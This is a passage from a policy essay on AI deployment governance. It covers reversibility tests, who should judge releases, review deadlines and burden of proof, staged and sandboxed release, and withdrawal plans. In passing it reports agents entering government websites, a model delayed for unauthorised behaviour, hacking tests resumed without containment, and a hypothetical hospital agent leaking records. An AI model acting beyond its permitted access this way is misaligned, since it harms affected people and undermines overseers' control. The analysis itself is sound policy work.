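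| Decision | Reversibility | Severity | Capability | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a weak open-weight model | Wait | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Publishing a highly capable open-weight model | Wait | Wait if the worst case is catastrophic | Test first | Block only if it adds much to existing danger and blocking would help |
| Offering a highly capable hosted model | Proceed if the provider can withdraw it | Wait if the worst case is catastrophic | Test first | Same two questions, but monitoring makes a block less likely |
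| Automating benefit decisions | Proceed if officials can cancel each decision | Depends on whether many moderate harms count as severe | Proceed | Outside the test |

All four tests can justify delaying the highly capable open-weight model, so that case does little to help choose between them. Delaying the weak model under the reversibility rule is clearly a mistake, because nobody benefits from the delay.

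The hosted model is a harder case. Someone could use it to help make a weapon before the provider noticed, and switching it off would not bring back the victims. A defender of the rule could answer that such a decision isn't reversible, because nobody could undo its effects. That follows from the definition used here, but the official now has to predict what people might do with the model and how bad it would be. The test then depends on severity, even for a model the provider can switch off.

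The newer tests miss the benefits program. It needs no advanced AI, so a capability test would exempt it, and it kills nobody directly, so Buytaert's questions don't cover it. Neither he nor Amodei offered a test for welfare offices, which is no fault of theirs, but a government that adopted only their tests would have no protection against another Robodebt.

A severity test would catch Robodebt only if officials added up the harm to everyone affected, rather than considering a single debt. Sunstein's principle about catastrophes might not cover even the total harm, since a wealthy country can bear it, although some families couldn't pay.

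### Reversibility as one factor

Defenders of the weak form can accept most of this, because they claim only that irreversibility should count in the decision, not that it justifies delay by itself. *Beyond the Binary* takes this kind of approach, in which developers open a model in tiers according to its assessed risk. The earlier estimate of harm, the rate of damage multiplied by the time until it stops, suggests how much reversibility should count.

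A model's total harm depends on both its severity, which affects the harm per month, and its reversibility, which affects how long the harm lasts. Suppose a highly capable hosted model does 100 units of harm a month and its provider withdraws it after one month, for a total of 100. An open-weight model that does the same monthly harm for five years does 6,000. If rivals would have published an equal model after four months anyway, its release adds only 400 of those units. A weak open-weight model that does 0.1 units a month for ten years does 12, the least of the three, even though nobody can recall it.

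Reversibility matters much more when the harm is severe than when it is slight, because the two factors multiply. A scoring system that adds points, like Canada's, can't reflect this, because an answer on reversibility counts the same whether the AI system schedules appointments or decides who may enter the country.

Multiplication still needs numbers that officials don't have, and a regulator free to weigh several factors can defend almost any decision. A company would find such a regulator harder to predict than one with a fixed list, and unpredictability was one of the complaints about the Fable 5 order. The strong form at least gives an answer that people can check. Considering the factors in a fixed order can keep some of that clarity. A regulator could first ask whether a decision could do serious harm, counting everyone affected, and leave it alone if not. If it could, the regulator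 would then ask how quickly and completely someone could reverse the decision, and require more evidence before approval when reversal would be slower or less complete.

OpenAI already treats its own models roughly this way, since it hosted ChatGPT Agent at a capability level that would have stopped it from publishing gpt-oss if gpt-oss had reached it.

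## Who would apply the test, and what would the delay be for?

OpenAI could hold gpt-oss to a stricter standard than ChatGPT Agent because it had built both models and set the thresholds. A society-wide rule needs someone to classify decisions that other people make, often quickly and with a lot of money at stake. That could be the developer, a regulator, an independent evaluator or a group of citizens.

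### Four possible judges

The developer starts with the most information. It has the test results, knows whether it has kept the previous version, and can give an answer within a day. It knows less about how strangers will use the product, and it has an incentive, described earlier, to call its own decision reversible.

Developers sometimes delay models voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI postponed its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, though no authority required it to. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quoted the company's head of safety systems, who said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. But OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had got into government websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so the case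 doesn't show what a developer would do when few people were watching. Developers can also judge the same model differently. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

A regulator can compare several developers and has access to secret intelligence about attackers, but it depends on the companies for most other facts. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, and that government testing is mainly useful for giving officials a head start on what is coming.

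A regulator also gets more blame for a disaster it allowed than for a benefit it delayed, so it may delay too much. Politicians may use the power to delay against companies they dislike. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of this. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was suing to overturn the label. The government stopped Fable 5 within three days of its launch, but it writes general rules much more slowly. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the government took about two months to finish its testing framework for advanced models, which was still unpublished in mid-October.

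An independent evaluator knows only what the developer lets it see, as METR found with gpt-oss. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Evaluators may also want to please the company that pays them, because a company that picks its own auditor can choose a different one the next year. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

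There is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors makes audits less accurate, and that governments can fix this. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory met the pollution limit when it didn't, and the factories then polluted less. Evaluating an AI model requires more judgement than measuring pollution, so similar changes might help less.

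A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Its members aren't selling a product or running for election. Companies would find it harder to lobby them than to lobby officials, although the organisers can still influence the result through their choice of experts. Members usually start with little technical knowledge and need months to reach their recommendations, and officials may be unable to show them classified tests.

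An assembly would be a poor judge of whether a developer can recall a file, but it would be better at deciding what "bearable cost" and "useful time" mean in the definition of a reversible decision. Whether a family can reasonably wait three years for a refund isn't a technical question, so an engineer's answer deserves no special weight.

It would make sense for the developer to supply the facts, for an evaluator it didn't choose to check them, and for a regulator to decide within limits set by others. This would take longer than letting the developer decide, so it is justified only for decisions that could do serious harm.

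### When nobody is sure

The burden of proof determines what happens in doubtful cases, and the earlier evidence on misjudgements suggests there will be many. If an official thinks there is an even chance that nobody could undo a decision, the decision waits when the developer has to show that it is reversible, but goes ahead when the regulator has to show that it is irreversible.

Who bears the burden of proof should depend on how likely harm is. As the example based on Gans's model showed, the more likely the harm, the less sure an official needs to be that a decision is irreversible before choosing caution. So the developer should have to prove reversibility when harm is fairly likely, and the regulator should have to prove irreversibility when it is less likely. Putting the burden on the developer is also more practical, because it can easily show that it has kept the old version, while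 a regulator would struggle to show that it hasn't. The exception is a small developer or a volunteer, who may abandon a harmless project if proving reversibility is too burdensome.

Somebody also has to decide whether an action goes ahead or stays blocked when a time limit runs out. American drug law has tried both. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug was still not on general sale in the United States when doctors in Germany linked it to severe birth defects in late 1961.

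In 1962 Congress changed the default so that a new drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the new law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs. Other researchers attributed much of the fall to different causes.

Current proposals for AI mostly resemble the 1938 law. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to name its legal authority and give reasons. De Mooy also proposes an appeal to a separate authority, and reviews that end in one of five ways: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the government 30 days for a compulsory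 review, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer deploy the model if the government missed its deadline.

This default is reasonable for a hosted model, since the provider can withdraw it if a late test goes badly. For an open-weight model, a missed deadline would have the same effect as approving a release that nobody could undo. A better rule would let hosted models go ahead when the deadline passed but hold back the weights of highly capable models until officials had decided. Officials could then block a release by doing nothing, so developers would need the right to take overdue cases to court.

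The time limit also means little unless everyone knows when the period starts. De Mooy notes that when the government slowed the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, it defined neither the start of the period nor the grounds for extending it. Kelsey's decisions to restart the period turned out well, but an official with a worse reason could do the same.

### Thirty days and forty-seven weeks

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order behind the testing framework. It lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". Wider release can come later still. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out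 any compulsory licence.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The president delayed signing the order because he worried about losing the lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and Chatham House says the cut reportedly followed lobbying. The final number seems to reflect bargaining more than an estimate of how long the work takes.

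Later that month the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first, and the restricted period lasted about two weeks. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The government was therefore judging the customers as well as the model. De Mooy found no published criteria for how it chose the roughly 100 organisations with early access by August.

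The table compares these delays with the time public deliberation has taken. The averages come from a 2020 OECD survey. It covered only a few full citizens' assemblies but many more citizens' juries, which are smaller and consider narrower questions.

| Process | Time allowed or taken | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing under the June order | Up to 30 days | Measure hacking ability and choose early users |
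| Restricted release of GPT-5.6 | About two weeks | Limit who could misuse the model at first |
| Postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until the model meets OpenAI's standard | Reduce unauthorised behaviour |
| Average citizens' jury | 4 days of meetings over 5 weeks | Advise on one narrow question |
| Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 5 weekends over 5 months | Recommend whether to change the constitution |
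| French citizens' convention on climate, 2019–20 | 7 sessions over almost 9 months | Propose ways to cut emissions |
| Average citizens' assembly | About 19 days of meetings over 47 weeks | Advise on a complex question |

Strikes and the pandemic lengthened the French convention, but it would have taken more than 90 days without them. An average jury would take slightly more than 30 days, not counting the weeks organisers need to recruit members and prepare the evidence. Thirty days is enough for testing, since American and British evaluators produced preliminary results on Kimi K3 in a week. That period may also give companies time to fix some software flaws a new model can find, and the order lets the government help choose which organisations get the model early to do this.

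So the delays of 2026 gave officials time to test and prepare, but not to consult the public. That is a legitimate use of delay, as long as nobody presents the month as time for society to decide. Because the framework exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, the government uses the month only for models that a provider can withdraw. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* quotes Martijn Rasser, of a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who objected that this "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

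OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra until the model improved, rather than for a set number of days. A condition like that suits a delay meant to reduce harm, since the danger may be just as great after a fixed period. It also lets whoever judges the condition extend the delay indefinitely. OpenAI has a commercial reason not to do that, but a regulator doesn't, so a delay imposed by a regulator needs an end date or regular renewal as well.

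### Limits set before the emergency

If public deliberation took place earlier, it would not have to fit inside the delay. One proposal would have a citizens' assembly say what society values and how much risk it accepts, and judge after an emergency whether officials acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose the technical incident, because the work needs their expertise and sharing the details with an assembly might spread dangerous information. Officials would choose the emergency response, because it has to be quick, but within limits that an assembly helped to set in advance.

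Such an assembly might decide, for instance, that officials may suspend a hosted model for up to 14 days on written evidence of serious danger, that only a judge may extend the suspension, and that hospitals must get enough warning to switch to an alternative. Officials could then act on the same day a danger was reported. A second assembly could later check whether they had stayed within those limits.

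Before the order against Fable 5, for example, an assembly could have considered whether keeping foreigners out was worth cutting off every user, for how long, and on what evidence. In *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, calls for published criteria on similar points, including which abilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice is required, and how to appeal.

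A legislature could set such limits too. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, goes further and calls for the kind of licensing or review body that the June order was written to avoid. An assembly can't replace the legislature, which has to pass any limits into law, but it could consider what the public will tolerate when no particular company's product is in dispute.

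Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, has objected to regulation in general, saying a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after officials finished writing it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. That may be nearly true of a list of dangerous abilities, but it is much less true of a rule that a suspension must have written reasons and end after a fixed time, because such a rule limits officials rather than describing models.

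Enforcing the limits is harder. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public decision-making by how much power the authority gives up. At the lowest level above zero, an assembly only advises. Higher up, its decisions take effect unless the authority vetoes them under criteria fixed beforehand, and above that they bind the authority. At the next level, a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met. At that level, any suspension longer than 30 days could automatically trigger a citizens' jury.

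The French convention was close to the advisory end. President Macron promised to pass its proposals on without a filter, but his government changed or dropped many of them. The members met again in 2021 and gave the government's response about 3 out of 10, but they could not make the government act differently. If an assembly's decisions are binding, however, the authority has to carry out even a badly informed one. Ovadya and colleagues therefore advise checking the quality of the process first.

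### Making decisions easier to reverse

Who decides and how long the delay lasts would matter less if more decisions were easy to undo. Gans recommended spending money on making decisions easier to undo, and four methods are available.

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February and larger ones in May and August. The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed in November, almost nine months after the first. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. One group at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk. OpenAI reported no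 strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI could have cancelled the larger versions at any point, but it couldn't recall the versions it had already published, so each step was a smaller irreversible decision. Staging also depends on what rivals publish. In August 2019 two students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing, so OpenAI's final wait of more than two months held back little. Staging works better for a hosted model because the provider can reverse each step, much as the adaptive speed limits described earlier would let a regulator hold a technology at its current scale. It limits how many people a mistake reaches, but it doesn't repair the harm to those people.

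*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers based on who gets access. Most models would remain open to everyone. For a highly capable model with clear scientific benefits, credentialed researchers could download the weights through a verified-access programme, much as they now apply for access to large medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could use a sandbox, a controlled system that lets them work with the model without downloading its files. Some models might never qualify for any open tier.

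Access to a model is much easier to reverse when researchers use it in a sandbox than when they download it. The LLaMA leak showed how little vetting protects files that people can pass on. A developer can end all access to a sandbox by closing it, although it can't take back what researchers have already learned. The sandbox costs money to run, and someone must choose who gets in. De Mooy worries that small firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place.

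When a permission expires, someone has to decide to renew it, whereas an open-ended permission continues unless someone makes the effort to end it, and nobody may want to. Ovadya and colleagues mention decisions that bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. Similarly, when European medicine regulators approve a drug early on limited evidence, the approval lasts a year, and the company has to keep supplying data to renew it.

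A two-year permission for Robodebt would have run out in 2017, about two years before the government gave up the method. The same ministers might still have renewed it, so someone who wasn't counting on the savings would need to decide on renewal. Deadlines can also slip, as when the European Union extended its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate by a year in 2022 because the safety review was running late. An expiry date makes a permission easier to reverse, but it can't bring back employees who left in the meantime. It also can't disable published weights, which keep working after any licence has lapsed.

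De Mooy suggests that if the reviewing authority repeatedly fails to report on its work, its powers should lapse or go back to the legislature for renewal. The same rule could apply to the delay, so that a restriction that benefited large companies would need new support to continue.

A tested plan for withdrawing from a technology makes it easier to restore the earlier situation. Since January 2025, a law has required European banks and insurers to have such a plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical function, to test it sufficiently and to review it periodically. Most users of AI have no such duty. De Mooy writes that Anthropic's customers learned from the Fable 5 suspension, without warning, that a government could switch off a vendor they depended on. A hospital that had practised working without the model would have lost less. Its preparation would also have made it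 easier for the government to order a suspension, or for the hospital to abandon a model that had started to make mistakes.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that US agencies have issued for incidents during the training and testing of AI. They include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before agents resume work, and telling the government. In July, after the software store crashed, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests without confirming that the behaviour was contained.

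Withdrawal plans become outdated as staff leave and suppliers drop old products, so an organisation has to repeat the test to learn whether it can still go back. Even a perfect test covers only the organisation's own systems. For example, if a hospital's AI agent has published a patient's records, the hospital can return to its old way of working the same afternoon, but strangers will still be able to read the records.
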